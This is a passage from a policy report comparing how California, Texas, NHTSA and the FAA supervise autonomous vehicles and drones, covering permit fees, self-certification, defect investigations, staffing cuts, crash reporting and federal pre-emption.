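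The fees raise little money for technical review. A deployment application or amendment costs $3,275. California DMV's *Initial Statement of Reasons* (2025), which proposed the new rules, listed a fee of $3,600 for a driverless testing permit and $70 to modify one. The $70 covers changes to the car's territory, speed or type of road, even though the department says that changes to operating conditions need substantive review. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 33 (Aguiar-Curry)* (2025) gives an idea of what such work costs. The committee expected the DMV to need consultants and $475,000 a year of staff work for a single evaluation of the technology and its effects on safety and jobs. The staff work alone would take the fees from 145 deployment applications, and only three companies held deployment permits in June 2026. Fees were unlikely to pay for a team of engineers, so the department's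 technical competence depends on how much the legislature will spend.

### The December 2025 power cut

A power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025 showed why the state wanted better data. Traffic signals went dark, and Waymo's cars stopped for at least two minutes 1,593 times. Emergency dispatchers called the company 31 times to get cars moved, and one dispatcher waited on hold for 53 minutes. Mayor Daniel Lurie finally contacted Waymo's chief executive to demand that the cars leave the streets. Waymo has since updated its software to cope better with dark signals.

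The new rules were not yet in force, so the power cut did not test them. If they had been, the DMV could have restricted the fleet, and city officials could have electronically ordered the cars out of an area. A 53-minute wait would clearly have broken the 30-second rule for emergency callers, and the dispatchers would have had their own record of it.

Under the new rules, companies must report "immobilisations" every quarter, including how long each lasted and whether the car blocked an emergency vehicle. A stop counts only if the car cannot continue and somebody has to retrieve it or drive it, on the spot or remotely. A car that waits ten minutes at a dark traffic signal for advice from remote staff and then drives on does not count. Many of the 1,593 stops may have been of this kind, since the Assembly Transportation Committee notes that the cars eventually completed their trips and returned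 to their depot. The quarterly reports could therefore leave out much of an event that blocked streets across the city, unless the department asked for the details separately.

### Good crash records and weak supervision

The industry can point to Waymo's safety record. Waymo's researchers reported in 2025 that its cars had 85 per cent fewer crashes with suspected serious injuries over 56.7 million driverless miles than human drivers would have had in the same places. The company did the comparison itself, but the difference is large, and it would be a mistake to assume that Waymo is like Cruise.

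State officials were more cautious at a legislative hearing in June 2026, which CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Transportation* (2026) transcribes. Bernard Soriano of the DMV said that it was too early to say definitively whether the cars were safer, but that the evidence seemed to be heading in the right direction. His colleague Miguel Acosta described about 983 collisions during testing. In roughly 40 per cent of them a human driver had hit the autonomous car from behind, and 68 per cent caused only minor damage. Most of the collisions happened with a test driver on board. The mileage is also still too small to settle whether the cars cause fewer deaths, because Waymo drove 61.5 million miles between 2023 and the third quarter of 2025, while Americans drive roughly 80 million for each road death.

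The Commission praised Cruise's safety record less than eight weeks before the crash at Fifth and Market. A low crash rate is good evidence about the operator that achieved it, but much weaker evidence about whether the state could recognise a worse operator, because a careful company can have few crashes under almost any supervisor. The crash rate also excludes the delays that stationary cars cause to fire engines and buses.

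## Texas since 2025: authorisation by self-certification

Until 2025, Texas law barred state agencies and cities from regulating the operation of self-driving vehicles. Senate Bill 2807, enacted that June, kept the ban for cities but gave the job of authorising driverless commercial vehicles to the Texas Department of Motor Vehicles (TxDMV), which registers vehicles and licenses car dealers. Texas therefore has the kind of permit Arizona lacked in 2018, but TxDMV must grant it to any company that completes the application.

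Most of the bill's final text is about automated vehicles, but it seems to have started out as a bill about safety devices in trucks. The sponsor's statement of intent, in the Senate Research Center's *Bill Analysis* (2025), is about trucking companies that hesitate to install these devices because close monitoring might legally turn their contractors into employees. The statement mentions automated vehicles only in a closing line about which laws the bill amends.

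### What an applicant submits

Texas requires an authorisation to carry goods or passengers commercially on its roads in a Level 4 or 5 automated vehicle without a human driver. Operating without one is a misdemeanour, and each day counts as a separate offence. Private use is exempt. The law also appears not to cover tests with a driver at the controls. If so, it would not have covered Uber's operation in Tempe.

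According to TxDMV's *Automated Vehicles Regulatory Program*, the applicant acknowledges that each vehicle can obey Texas traffic law, carries a recording device, has an automated driving system that complies with federal law, can reach a "minimal risk condition" (usually a safe stop) if that system fails, has a Texas title and registration, and has enough insurance. The applicant also certifies that it has given the Texas Department of Public Safety, which includes the state police, a plan that tells emergency crews how to deal with the vehicle.

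Officials can easily check registration and insurance. In California, a company would need a safety case to support its claims that its vehicles obey traffic law and stop safely, but Texas accepts the company's signed certification.

The adopted rules, published with the department's replies to public comments in TxDMV's *Chapter 220. Automated Motor Vehicles* (2025), also require the company's contact details, business type and state file number, and each vehicle's identification number, year, make and model. The department chose the vehicle fields to match its title and registration form, and a police officer can use them to check whether a car belongs to an authorised fleet. They do not cover where the car drives, in what weather, which software it runs or whether it has crashed.

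The department must approve any application it has verified as complete. The authorisation costs nothing and never expires, whereas California makes companies earn a series of permits. Clint Thompson, head of the Motor Carrier Division, explained at a meeting in June 2026 that applicants do not have to submit any documents. He said that many companies were already operating and that the department "did not want to get in the way of business" (TxDMV, *Automated Vehicle Regulation Advisory Committee Board Meeting*, 2026).

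### When the department may act

To restrict or revoke an authorisation on safety grounds, the department must determine that a vehicle is not in safe operational condition and that its operation endangers the public. A vehicle's operation endangers the public if it has caused serious bodily injury or is likely to. TxDMV's *Law Enforcement Support for Automated Vehicle Authorization Regulation* (2026), an information sheet for police, explains that serious bodily injury covers death or a substantial risk of it, serious permanent disfigurement, and prolonged loss or impairment of a bodily function.

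The department must then send the company a notice with its evidence and allow a reasonable period to correct the problem. If the company does not certify a correction in that time, the department issues a decision. The company has ten days to request a review, and the department has ten days to complete it. The restriction or suspension takes effect only after these steps. The company can still ask for a hearing before an administrative judge, and if none takes place within 60 days of the final determination, the sanction lapses automatically.

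If the department gives a company 14 days to fix a fault and issues its decision as soon as that period ends, a company that uses every deadline can keep its cars on the road for 34 days after the notice. By contrast, California suspended Cruise's driverless permits with immediate effect.

Texas's power of immediate suspension applies only when a company fails to update its application documents, and the department must lift the suspension promptly once they arrive. The department therefore cannot stop a fleet at once over a crash. It hopes to use this power to improve safety by asking a company it is worried about to renew its signed statements within five days, but a confident or careless company can simply sign them again.

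The correction stage also depends on technical competence. The company must explain in its certificate how it fixed the problem, for example by adjusting the driving software. Judging whether the fix works takes much the same skills as reviewing a safety case. If nobody at the department has those skills, the department has to take the company's word that the problem is fixed, as it does for the original authorisation.

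### A budget for judges

The Legislative Budget Board's *Fiscal Note, 89th Legislative Regular Session* (2025) estimated what the bill would cost the department. It allowed $195,000 once, for software to issue authorisations and keep track of vehicles. Every later cost was for hearings. The state's hearings office expected seven cases a year, each taking 52 hours of a judge's time at $207.90 an hour:

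7 × 52 × $207.90 = $75,676 a year.

The first year's figure was lower, at $21,622, or two hearings at the same rate. The five-year total is $519,326, of which $324,326 pays for judges.

The fiscal note includes no money for engineers or other new staff, although the state planned for 364 hours a year of judges' time to hear appeals against the department's decisions. A fiscal note counts only additional costs, so existing employees might make those decisions. But their experience is mostly with car dealers and trucking companies, and a judge will expect the department to defend its evidence against a developer's engineers.

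Later budgets did not fill the gap. TxDMV's *Fiscal Year 2026 Operating Budget* (2025) gives enforcement $11.75 million and 154 posts, up from about 129 posts the year before. This covers all the department's enforcement, including about 24,000 cases a year, not counting disputes over defective new cars. A schedule of recent laws that affect the budget omits Senate Bill 2807, though it includes $357,700 for software that lets people record their military status when they register a car.

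The department's draft budget request for 2028 and 2029 is similar. Its finance chief told the board in June 2026 that the only exceptional item was seven posts for the authority that funds work against vehicle theft, according to TxDMV's *Board Meeting* (2026). Most of the increase in the basic budget was for postage, licence plates and a building. Another 2025 bill proposed a 13-member Autonomous Vehicle Commission attached to the department. The Legislative Budget Board expected the commission to cost about $1.29 million in 2026, roughly six times its first-year estimate for Senate Bill 2807.

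TxDMV gets some unpaid expertise from an advisory committee it created for input on regulating automated vehicles. Of the 20 members who introduced themselves at the June meeting, 11 worked for self-driving developers or carmakers, including a programme manager from Tesla's AI team. The members elected an employee of the trucking developer Kodiak as chair and one from a Volkswagen subsidiary as first vice chair. The second vice chair is a research engineer at the University of Texas, and three other members enforced trucking rules for the police in California or Texas before joining developers. The members know far more about the technology than a licensing clerk does. However, the committee advises only on what the department refers to it, and most of the members who could explain a safety problem work for companies that might have one.

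### What Austin and Dallas asked for

Nine commenters responded to the draft rules in 2025. Two were cities, Austin and Dallas, and they asked for most of the information that the application leaves out. Austin wanted companies to train local emergency crews before deployment, in classrooms, with real vehicles and in simulated incidents. It also wanted a 24-hour emergency contact and copies of the plans that companies file with the state. It asked the department to specify which data companies must give cities about routes, collisions, operating conditions, fleet size and encounters with emergency crews. Dallas asked for safety documentation, including crash history, and for public information about approved operators.

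The department replied that nearly all of this lay outside its rulemaking authority. It gave the same answer to an individual who thought the cars should have to pass a driving test. This is a plausible reading of the statute, which lists what applicants must provide and requires the department to approve those who provide it. The statute also lets the department adopt rules "necessary to administer" the programme, but the department chose not to test how broadly that phrase could be interpreted.

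Austin also proposed requiring companies to report major changes to their operating conditions, higher speeds and the removal of human controls. The department answered that the law does not expressly require this. A company might have to update its signed statements if a change affected one of them, but the company is the first to judge whether it does. In response to Austin, the department did clarify that adding a vehicle to a fleet counts as a material change, which the company must report within 30 days.

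The department was willing to turn industry down. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, a carmakers' group, wanted ten business days instead of five calendar days to answer requests for updated documents. The department refused, reasoning that a responsible operator of a safe vehicle should not find the paperwork difficult. It does allow extensions but requires a company to give reasons for wanting one, explaining that the company is "in the best position to know" about its vehicles and the industry.

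This is a fair comment on deadlines, and it is probably true of every developer. But the rules give the department no regular second source to check the company's account against. Cities might have supplied one, but the law bars them from regulating the operation of automated vehicles, and the department told Austin that it alone administers authorisations. Local police can still enforce traffic law by issuing citations to the authorised company, which is simpler than California's system of notices of noncompliance.

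### The first months

The requirement became enforceable on 28 May 2026, and TxDMV's *Texas Begins Enforcement of Commercial Automated Vehicle Requirements* (2026) announced an online complaint form a few days later. By 29 June the department had authorised 16 companies and 1,457 vehicles. It does not publish a full list of them, but anyone who knows a company's name can look it up.

At the June meeting, the enforcement director, Corrie Thompson, said that staff were evaluating incoming complaints. She said some were for other parts of the department to handle, and companies named in the rest could expect a request for information to support or rebut the allegation. She gave no total and reported no restriction or suspension. The department publishes individual cases only after closing them with a sanction, although its annual reports also count those it closes for lack of evidence or because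 it found no violation.

Waymo's service in Austin had already drawn dozens of complaints about cars stalling, speeding and crashing, according to FOX 4's *Texas DMV launches authorization system for automated commercial vehicles*. ABC13 Houston's *New state law aims to create safety guidelines for autonomous vehicles* (2026) describes a Waymo car that tried to enter a Houston carpool lane the wrong way in March 2026 and another that drove into floodwater in April. Waymo recalled about 3,500 vehicles after a car entered a flooded Texas road.

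In late 2025 Austin's school district reported that cameras on its buses had repeatedly recorded Waymo cars passing while the buses were stopped for children. Waymo issued a software recall that December, months before the state's new powers took effect. The district had installed the cameras to catch human drivers, and without them it would have had to rely on bus drivers' memories.

The legal threshold is hard to apply to these incidents. A stalled car that blocks a fire engine will usually fall below it, even if the delay matters greatly to someone waiting for the engine. A car that passes a stopped school bus might meet it, but an official would have to show that serious injury was likely. If a fleet passed 20 stopped buses and hurt nobody, the risk of injury could still be as high as about 15 per cent each time, by the rule of three. The official can therefore learn little from counting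 harmless incidents, and needs to know why the software failed to stop and whether it would have detected a child.

Tesla's service in Austin shows how much a company can change without the state examining it. Techdirt's *Trump NHTSA ‘Investigates’ Tesla Robotaxis* (2025) reports that the service began in June 2025 with about a dozen Model Y cars, each with a human observer in the front seat. By September 2026 Tesla was deploying about 1,000 Cybercabs, which have no steering wheel or brake pedal, according to ABC News' *Feds launch probe into Tesla's deployment of Cybercab vehicles* (2026). Tesla needs a state authorisation to carry passengers commercially in driverless cars. If it holds one, it can add a Cybercab by supplying the same four details as for any other car, along with the signed statements. Removing human controls is the kind of change that Austin had wanted companies to report.

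Federal regulators opened an investigation a day after the rides began, according to ABC News' *Feds open probe into Musk's steering-wheel-free taxis* (2026). *Tesla's Cybercab is under federal investigation almost immediately after hitting the streets* (Holt, 2026) reports that they would review the process and data Tesla had used to certify the car. This matters in Texas because one of the six statements is that the vehicle's driving system complies with federal law. For a new design like the Cybercab, that state certificate depends on a federal one that Tesla also wrote.

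### How the department would learn of a danger

The case for the Texas design is reasonable. Entry is cheap, which helps small developers most, and a truck can drive from Dallas to Houston under one set of rules. The state also avoids paying officials to approve safety cases they may not understand, since such approvals could give the public false confidence. Instead, it acts when there is evidence of danger. If most operators are as careful as Waymo's crash record suggests Waymo is, reviewing all of them in advance would mostly cause delay. However, Ardary (2026), in *Poll*, reports that Texans support self-driving vehicles but want stronger safety standards and more accountability from the companies.

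The Reason Foundation, a libertarian think tank, argues that it is too early to judge Texas's autonomous vehicle programme. In testimony to a state senate committee in August 2026, published as *Texas should collect more data before evaluating its autonomous vehicle program* (2026), it pointed out that the programme had been fully operational for only three months. It urged lawmakers to ensure robust data collection under the existing framework, and said the department's reviews of complaints about serious injury were particularly valuable.

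Three months is too short to tell whether the programme makes roads safer, and waiting will help only if the right data accumulate in the meantime. Complaints are a poor substitute for crash and mileage reports. They depend on what bystanders notice and bother to report, so a busy street in Austin will produce more of them than an empty interstate at night. Ten complaints about a company might also mean that its fleet is dangerous or just very large, and the department does not collect the mileage data needed to tell which.

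Complaints are least useful for detecting faults in the software. A pedestrian can report that a car came too close, but not that it lost track of her four times first. The department needs the vehicle's logs to find that out, but its power to suspend a company immediately for withholding documents covers only the application papers. Federal crash reports and police reports help somewhat, but usually only after a collision. The Texas system relies on the department acting on evidence of danger, so the department needs a way to find that evidence before a crash.

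The legislature could fix part of this fairly cheaply by requiring companies to report their crashes, as Dallas suggested, along with their mileage and any major change in operating conditions. The department would then have data to evaluate, but it would also need someone able to evaluate the data, and its draft budget for 2028 and 2029 includes no such position.

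## The US road safety agency: wide powers and few specialists

A company that applies for a Texas authorisation certifies that its automated driving system complies with federal law, but no federal standard defines how well such a system must drive. NHTSA, the federal road safety agency, writes the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards, which cover equipment such as brakes, lights and seat belts. Manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet these standards and can then sell them without NHTSA's advance approval. NHTSA tests some vehicles once they are on sale, investigates suspected defects and can order a recall.

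Congress created the basis for this system in 1966 in response to rising road deaths, according to the Congressional Research Service's *NHTSA's Authorities and Rulemaking Process* (2026). Self-certification works fairly well for hardware. If a seat-belt anchor passes a pull test this year, an identical one should pass next year, and anyone who doubts the certificate can repeat the test.

It works less well for automated driving. *Automated Technologies* (2020), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, discusses the problem. A preliminary report that NHTSA commissioned in 2016 found that nearly half of the 73 standards referred to a human driver. It also found that more than 30 could pose problems for unconventional designs, such as cars without human controls, but it identified few obstacles for an ordinary car with an automated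 driving system. The standards therefore restrict a company that removes the steering wheel much more than one that installs poor driving software.

NHTSA's power over defects is broader. A vehicle can meet every standard and still have a defect that creates an unreasonable risk, and the manufacturer must then report the defect and recall the vehicle. Companies usually do this without an order. *NHTSA Has Not Fully Established and Applied Its Risk-Based Process* (2023), an audit by the Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General, records 966 recalls in 2019 but only 88 new investigations. A recall also applies nationwide, which no state can achieve.

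### Software that changes every month

Manufacturers certify a car when they build it. They do not need NHTSA's approval to rewrite its driving software a month later, and the agency may not learn what changed unless it asks. A defect investigation can easily outlast the software version it covers. NHTSA aims to finish the first stage, a preliminary evaluation, in 120 days, during which a company that updates its software monthly would release about four versions. The preliminary evaluations in the inspector general's sample from 2018 and 2019 had been open for an average of 617 days, long enough for about 20 versions.

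A large advantage of frequent updates is that a company can repair its whole fleet without calling cars into a workshop, but someone then has to check whether the repair worked. In November 2026 NHTSA was investigating whether Waymo's recall over illegal passing of stopped school buses had worked, because reports of the problem had continued, according to International Business Times' *Waymo's Driverless Cars Have a School Bus Problem* (2026). The inquiry covered nearly 2,900 cars.

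It would take a long time to show from road data alone that a repair had worked. By the rule of three, Waymo would need about 3,000 encounters with stopped buses without a violation to show with 95 per cent confidence that a new version illegally passes fewer than one in 1,000. The count would have to start again whenever Waymo changed the relevant software. An engineer who understood the original fault could test the repair directly, on a closed course or in simulation.

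### What the defects office overlooked

The inspector general has several times examined NHTSA's Office of Defects Investigation, which does this work. The most revealing audit followed General Motors' recall of 8.7 million cars with an ignition switch that could slip out of position while the car was moving, shutting off the engine and disabling the air bags. More than 110 deaths were linked to the fault.

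DOT Office of Inspector General's *Inadequate Data and Analysis Undermine NHTSA's Efforts* (2015) shows that the agency had the necessary evidence years earlier. In 2007 General Motors sent it a Wisconsin state trooper's report on a fatal crash. The trooper had searched NHTSA's website, found five complaints about switches turning off during driving, and concluded that this had probably kept the air bags from deploying. Two defects office employees reviewed the report, but neither noted the connection. Officials later told the auditors that, at the time, they had been unsure when the air bags were supposed to deploy.

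The auditors found similar gaps in expertise elsewhere in the office. Staff who interpreted statistical tests had no training or background in statistics, and three people who screened air-bag incidents had no training in air bags. The office also had no consistent model of what its test results would look like if there were no defects, so it could not tell a real warning from a chance result. An office that runs 1,000 comparisons and flags the most unusual 5 per cent will flag about 50 even if every car is sound.

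Understaffing made these problems worse. One employee did the first screening of about 330 consumer complaints a day and spent roughly half the day on other duties. Four hours of screening a day allows about 44 seconds per complaint. About 90 per cent of the complaints did not advance past this first screening.

The office also relied heavily on manufacturers' honesty. It could inspect their records to check the warning data they must submit, but officials said NHTSA had never done so. The office's director described an "honor system". One manufacturer left out about 1,700 death and injury claims. In 2011 or 2012, two employees asked the company about inconsistencies, but the office took no enforcement action until the company itself reported the omission in 2014.

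NHTSA wrote a training plan in response to an earlier audit, but *Additional Efforts Are Needed To Ensure NHTSA's Full Implementation* (DOT Office of Inspector General, 2016) found that the agency had not carried out the plan. NHTSA had also promised to record why investigations ran late, but 16 of the 24 late preliminary evaluations in the audit's sample had no explanation on file.

By 2021 the defects office had grown from 54 employees to 88, but it was opening no more investigations than before, averaging 18 preliminary evaluations a year from 2015 to 2017 and 17 a year from 2018 to 2021. The 2023 audit found that 26 of 27 investigations from 2018 and 2019 had missed their targets, as had seven of eight from 2021. The later preliminary evaluations had been open for 296 days on average, but this is not reliable evidence of progress because half of the 2021 sample was still unfinished and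 the final average would be higher.

Some of the delay came from poor organisation. Investigators had to search several databases that could not exchange information, and the office did not require them to record their discussions with manufacturers. In one case, the office decided not to investigate because it assumed after such a discussion that the company would act. Four months later, the company had done nothing and could not recall the conversation. More engineers would not have solved that problem, but staff also blamed limited resources, and the audit was done before the agency lost many of its staff in 2025.

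### A workforce nobody has fully assessed

In 2020, GAO examined whether the transport department as a whole had the skills to supervise automated technology. To identify those skills, it reviewed the literature and interviewed 15 organisations, including carmakers' associations, safety groups, universities and a city transport department. The organisations most often named regulatory expertise, engineering, data analysis and cybersecurity. The sample was small and not statistically representative, but the list is sensible, since reconstructing the Uber crash took both engineering and data analysis.

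The department's personnel office had surveyed staff in 2016 and 2020, asking employees and their supervisors to rate the employees' proficiency. The 2016 survey found gaps in regulatory and data analysis skills among engineers and other staff, as well as in judgement and problem-solving. According to GAO, the 2020 survey also found gaps, including in regulatory expertise, although the department had not yet summarised the results that September. These ratings are weak evidence of technical competence, because a supervisor who cannot read driving software is poorly placed to judge whether an employee can.

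The department left its statisticians and mathematicians out of both surveys because it did not class their occupations as "mission-critical". It surveyed cybersecurity staff only if they protected its own networks, so neither survey assessed its ability to judge whether someone could hack a car. Officials said that covering every relevant occupation would take too many resources, but the 2020 survey covered administrative assistants and financial analysts.

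The department did little about the gaps it had found. Its personnel office expected NHTSA and the department's other agencies to provide training, but officials at the three agencies GAO examined thought this was not their job, and none of the three offered training in data analysis. The department exceeded its target for the number of engineers, but its number of data analysts fell. NHTSA reported that 9 per cent of its engineer positions and 40 per cent of its economist positions were vacant.

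GAO made four recommendations, including that the department assess the missing occupations and check each year whether it was closing the gaps. GAO's website lists all four as open. In January 2026 the department said it had still not assessed the key positions and would do so once it had a dedicated workforce planner, but it gave no date for either. It had therefore cut staff in 2025 without knowing which of these skills it had. GAO's *Priority Open Recommendations* (2026), a June letter to the transport secretary, also repeated a call GAO first made in 2017 for a comprehensive plan for automated vehicles.

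### The cuts of 2025

The first cuts came in February 2025, when the Trump administration dismissed probationary employees across the government. NHTSA said it had laid off 4 per cent of its workforce of about 800 (Shepardson, 2025, *National Highway Traffic Safety Administration Laid Off 4% of Staff, Spokesperson Says*). *NHTSA Cuts Could Make Roads More Dangerous* (Ionescu, 2025) summarises a Washington Post report in which unnamed sources put the loss at 70 to 80 people, split about evenly between dismissals and buyouts. The accounts are compatible because the agency's figure, about 32 people, covers only layoffs.

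The dismissals included three of the seven people who oversaw the safety of automated vehicles, a team that was already very small. One dismissed engineer said that very few people in the federal government could understand the subject adequately and that the number was now "almost nonexistent". A dismissed employee has an obvious grievance, however, and NHTSA also has engineers in its research and defects offices.

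Condon (2025) reported in *Musk's DOGE is laying off workers at the auto safety agency* that NHTSA replied that it had kept the positions critical to its mission and was "still considerably larger" than four years earlier. The agency said it had grown by 30 per cent under President Biden. If that growth took it to 800 employees, it started from about 615, so its claim about its size was correct in February.

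Congressional data reviewed by Reuters showed NHTSA's workforce falling from 772 to 555 through financial incentives to leave, according to Burnett's *NHTSA to shed over 25% of workforce under new Trump rules*. Legis1's *NHTSA Facing Implementation Backlog On Mandated Safety Rules* (2026) gives 554 active employees in January 2026, down from a peak of 790 in 2024. By May there were 545, which USAFacts calculates is 7.9 per cent fewer than in 2012. That was nearly a third below the peak and about 11 per cent below the level before the Biden-era growth.

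The Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell Warns Trump Administration Gutting of NHTSA Puts Americans at Risk* reports two further claims that Senator Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, made at a hearing in 2026. She said that the automation office had at one point shrunk to four people, which fits the reported loss of three people from seven. She also said that NHTSA launched 41 per cent fewer recall investigations in 2025 than in 2024, and she blamed the cuts. That is plausible, but the number of investigations had barely changed when the defects office grew by more than half. The number can also fall because companies recall cars before the agency opens a case.

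Before Jonathan Morrison became head of NHTSA in September 2025, he told senators that the agency "cannot sit back and wait for problems to arise", according to Carrier Management (2025). Foley & Lardner, a law firm, calculates that NHTSA had a Senate-confirmed head for only five months between January 2017 and Morrison's arrival. The agency was still active in autumn 2026, when it was investigating both Waymo's repair and Tesla's Cybercab. But its total workforce figures do not show whether it had rebuilt the automation office.

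### Crash reports in place of inspection

One of NHTSA's two main ways of learning about automated vehicles it has not inspected is the voluntary safety self-assessment, in which a developer describes its approach to testing, cybersecurity and other matters. NHTSA neither approves nor grades the assessments it receives, and it declined to make them mandatory after the Tempe crash. They are useful for learning how a company thinks about safety, but the company can leave out anything it wants to hide.

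The other is compulsory. Since 2021, a standing general order has required manufacturers and operators to report certain crashes on public roads. It covers automated driving systems and Level 2 systems, which a human must supervise. NHTSA says it needs this oversight because the technology is changing rapidly and companies are testing it on public roads. A crash counts if the system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before it, even if the system handed back control just before impact. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by insurers, notes that this is the only national crash-reporting requirement of its kind (IIHS, 2026).

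In 2025 NHTSA amended the order. Companies now have five days to report the most serious crashes, up from one. They no longer have to report minor crashes of automated vehicles if the damage is below $1,000, or Level 2 crashes merely because a vehicle was towed. The damage threshold is reasonable, since reports of minor damage take up staff time and reveal little. Removing the towing criterion is harder to defend, because a crash can wreck a car without setting off an air bag or sending anyone to hospital. Tesla had criticised the order and safety groups had feared it would be abolished, so the amendment was milder than it might have been. In 2026 the agency proposed to keep collecting the reports for another three years, which Consumer Reports (2026) supported.

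The order gives NHTSA's small staff a national view of crashes that no state could assemble alone. But it does not require companies to report how far their cars have driven, so NHTSA cannot calculate a crash rate from the reports. Companies also do not have to report dangerous behaviour that causes no crash, such as a robotaxi passing a school bus or blocking a fire engine.

A company must also know about a crash and describe it honestly. Cruise knew what had happened when it left the dragging out of its reports, and it paid a federal penalty for the omission. Makers of Level 2 systems may not know that a reportable crash has occurred. After investigating fatal crashes in San Antonio and Philadelphia that involved hands-free driving systems, NTSB (2026) told NHTSA that manufacturers were not sufficiently aware of reportable crashes and that no federal rule required the cars to record the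 relevant data. Without that data, even a skilled investigator may be unable to establish what the system did.

NHTSA has a programme that sends its own investigators to selected crashes. FreightWaves' *OIG report flags ongoing safety challenges for DOT in highway safety* reports that a July 2025 audit criticised the programme's procedures and led to three recommendations that were still open.

### Should federal law displace state rules?

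Under existing law, once a federal standard covers an aspect of a vehicle's performance, states cannot enforce a different one. No federal standard covers automated driving, so states have had considerable freedom to set their own rules. Developers want Congress to restrict that freedom. The SELF DRIVE Act of 2026, a House bill, would require developers to prepare a safety case and would bar states from regulating how automated driving systems perform. The path of federal legislation remained uncertain at midyear, according to Inside Global Tech (2026), a law firm's blog.

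One argument for pre-emption, which is largely true, is that states lack the engineers to judge this technology. Texas budgeted for judges but no engineers, and California's permit fees would not cover a technical team. Software faults are also usually the same from state to state, so it would be wasteful for 50 state departments to hire scarce specialists to review the same safety case. In principle, a single strong federal office would judge the technology better.

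However, pre-emption would give NHTSA more work but no more staff. Texas alone had authorised 16 companies by June 2026. If each sent one safety case to an automation office of four, every employee would have four to review while the office was also trying to write standards, and software changes could require further reviews. NHTSA could borrow engineers from its other offices, but the whole agency has shrunk. Legis1 reports that Congress cut NHTSA's 2026 funding to $23 million below the administration's request, which was itself a reduction.

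In September 2026 the US Department of Transportation's *Trump's Transportation Secretary Sean P. Duffy Unveils New National AV Strategy* promised the first federal standards for the competency of automated vehicles, which would fill the most important gap in the certification system. The standards will probably take years. The Office of Management and Budget's entry for the planned rule on assessing the vehicles' performance describes a request for public comment on how to assess it, with objective and repeatable tests to follow. NHTSA has also been slow to issue rules in the past. Between 2012 and 2015 Congress ordered it to issue 22 rules, and by 2022 it had completed six, all late.

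The argument also leaves out what people outside Washington contribute. A state trooper connected the General Motors switch to the air bags when NHTSA's reviewers did not, and a school district's cameras recorded Waymo's cars passing buses. Neither discovery required a team of software engineers. States can also act in ways that NHTSA cannot. California took Cruise's driverless cars off the road immediately by suspending its permits, but NHTSA issues no operating permits that it could suspend.

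The shortage of engineers in the states is therefore a good reason to create federal standards and pay people to enforce them, but not to remove state rules first. Congress could pre-empt state performance rules only once a federal standard is in force, and leave states the power to collect incident data and suspend a dangerous fleet. Developers would face differing state rules for longer, but there would be no period when the states had lost their authority and NHTSA had no standard to enforce.

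## Drones: federal rules that local police are expected to help enforce

The federal government already has the kind of control over aviation that self-driving car developers want it to have over their vehicles' performance. According to GAO's *Drones* (2024), the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) asserts exclusive authority over aviation safety at any altitude, and its regulations override conflicting state or city rules. Local governments can still decide where drones take off and land, and police can charge someone who uses one to harass a neighbour, but police cannot enforce the FAA's flight rules. By contrast, local police can cite self-driving cars under state traffic law even in Texas, which bars its cities from regulating those cars.

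The FAA relies on local police to find drone pilots, record what happened and report it, because its own inspectors rarely see a drone fly. In 2019 GAO counted about 4,200 inspectors and technicians in 78 FAA district offices. They also certify aircraft and pilots and investigate incidents, and they do not patrol neighbourhoods. Drones under 55 pounds usually do not show up on radar and can take off from almost anywhere, so the FAA has little information about the dangerous flights it has the legal power to punish.

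### Thousands of exemptions

The first commercial drone flights amounted to a nationwide field test. The United States had no general rule for small commercial drones until 2016, so from September 2014 the FAA exempted operators from existing regulations case by case. Early applications took up to 215 days. The agency then had contractors check routine requests against a list, and monthly approvals rose from 34 in March 2015 to 314 in May. By the summer of 2016 it had granted more than 5,500 exemptions.

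*FAA Lacks a Risk-Based Oversight Process for Civil Unmanned Aircraft Systems*, a December 2016 audit by the Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General, found that the FAA did not verify, before or after approval, that operators met or understood their conditions. In practice, operators certified themselves. Some flew without the required pilot's licence, and others said they had not known they could not fly at night. Often the only address the FAA had for an operator was that of the lawyer who had filed the application. One operator flew in 12 places across six states within a month, and the district offices responsible for those places had no routine way of knowing about the flights.

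The FAA sometimes did not use information it had, just as NHTSA did not use the state trooper's report on the General Motors switch. Exemption holders had to send in monthly activity reports. For four months, one operator's reports showed illegal night flights by a drone with no registration number. Nobody acted until a regional inspector following up a complaint asked to see the reports.

By April 2016 the FAA had sent at least 625 letters to educate operators, but it had started only 30 enforcement actions and collected $22,805 in penalties. The general rule that took effect that August replaced most of the exemptions and required commercial pilots to pass a test on their knowledge of the rules.

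### What the 2019 study found

GAO spent a year and a half studying how the FAA enforced its drone rules. It analysed national records and interviewed inspectors at 11 FAA district offices, a state or local police agency near each office, and eight agents from the Law Enforcement Assistance Program, who act as the FAA's link to the police. The interview results do not represent the whole country, because GAO deliberately chose some offices that had taken many actions and some that had taken few.

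From October 2015 to October 2018, inspectors recorded about 5,500 drone "occurrences" and completed about 570 actions. About 470 were "compliance actions", such as counselling or extra training. The other 98 were enforcement actions, made up of 51 civil penalties, 44 administrative measures such as warning notices, and three suspensions or revocations of a pilot's certificate. The civil penalties ranged from $250 to $55,000.

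Enforcement actions therefore came to less than 2 per cent of occurrences. The 5,500 include general inquiries and reports that nobody could confirm, so this figure is not the share of offenders whom the FAA caught. The FAA's database did not record aircraft type, so officials had to search for drone entries by keyword. The agency could not easily tell from its records where or when people broke the rules, or which rules they broke.

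The FAA had a reasonable argument for preferring education. Its staff read a few hundred cases in which inspectors had identified the operator, and concluded that most of these operators had broken the rules unknowingly. It also told GAO that small drones had caused no reported deaths since the 2016 rule. However, the sample included only identified operators, and careless hobbyists are easier to identify than people trying to hide.

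How much an office did seems to have depended on its managers. Over the three years, 47 of the 78 offices took five or fewer compliance actions, while one took 59, more than double the next highest. Officials there said that management had made drones a priority and built relationships with local police, though more people may also fly drones in that district. Inspectors at seven of the 11 offices said that police generally supplied the most useful information.

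Ten of the 11 police bodies had responded to calls about drones, but nine said their officers may not know how to respond or what information to give the FAA. Two had never received any of the FAA's guidance. The agency had produced webinars, a guidance document and pocket-sized cards, but it had only about 15 assistance agents to reach roughly 20,000 law enforcement agencies, or more than 1,300 each. Seven of the eight agents GAO interviewed said they had received little drone training, and inspectors at ten of the 11 offices called their training insufficient.

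### One flight from sighting to sanction

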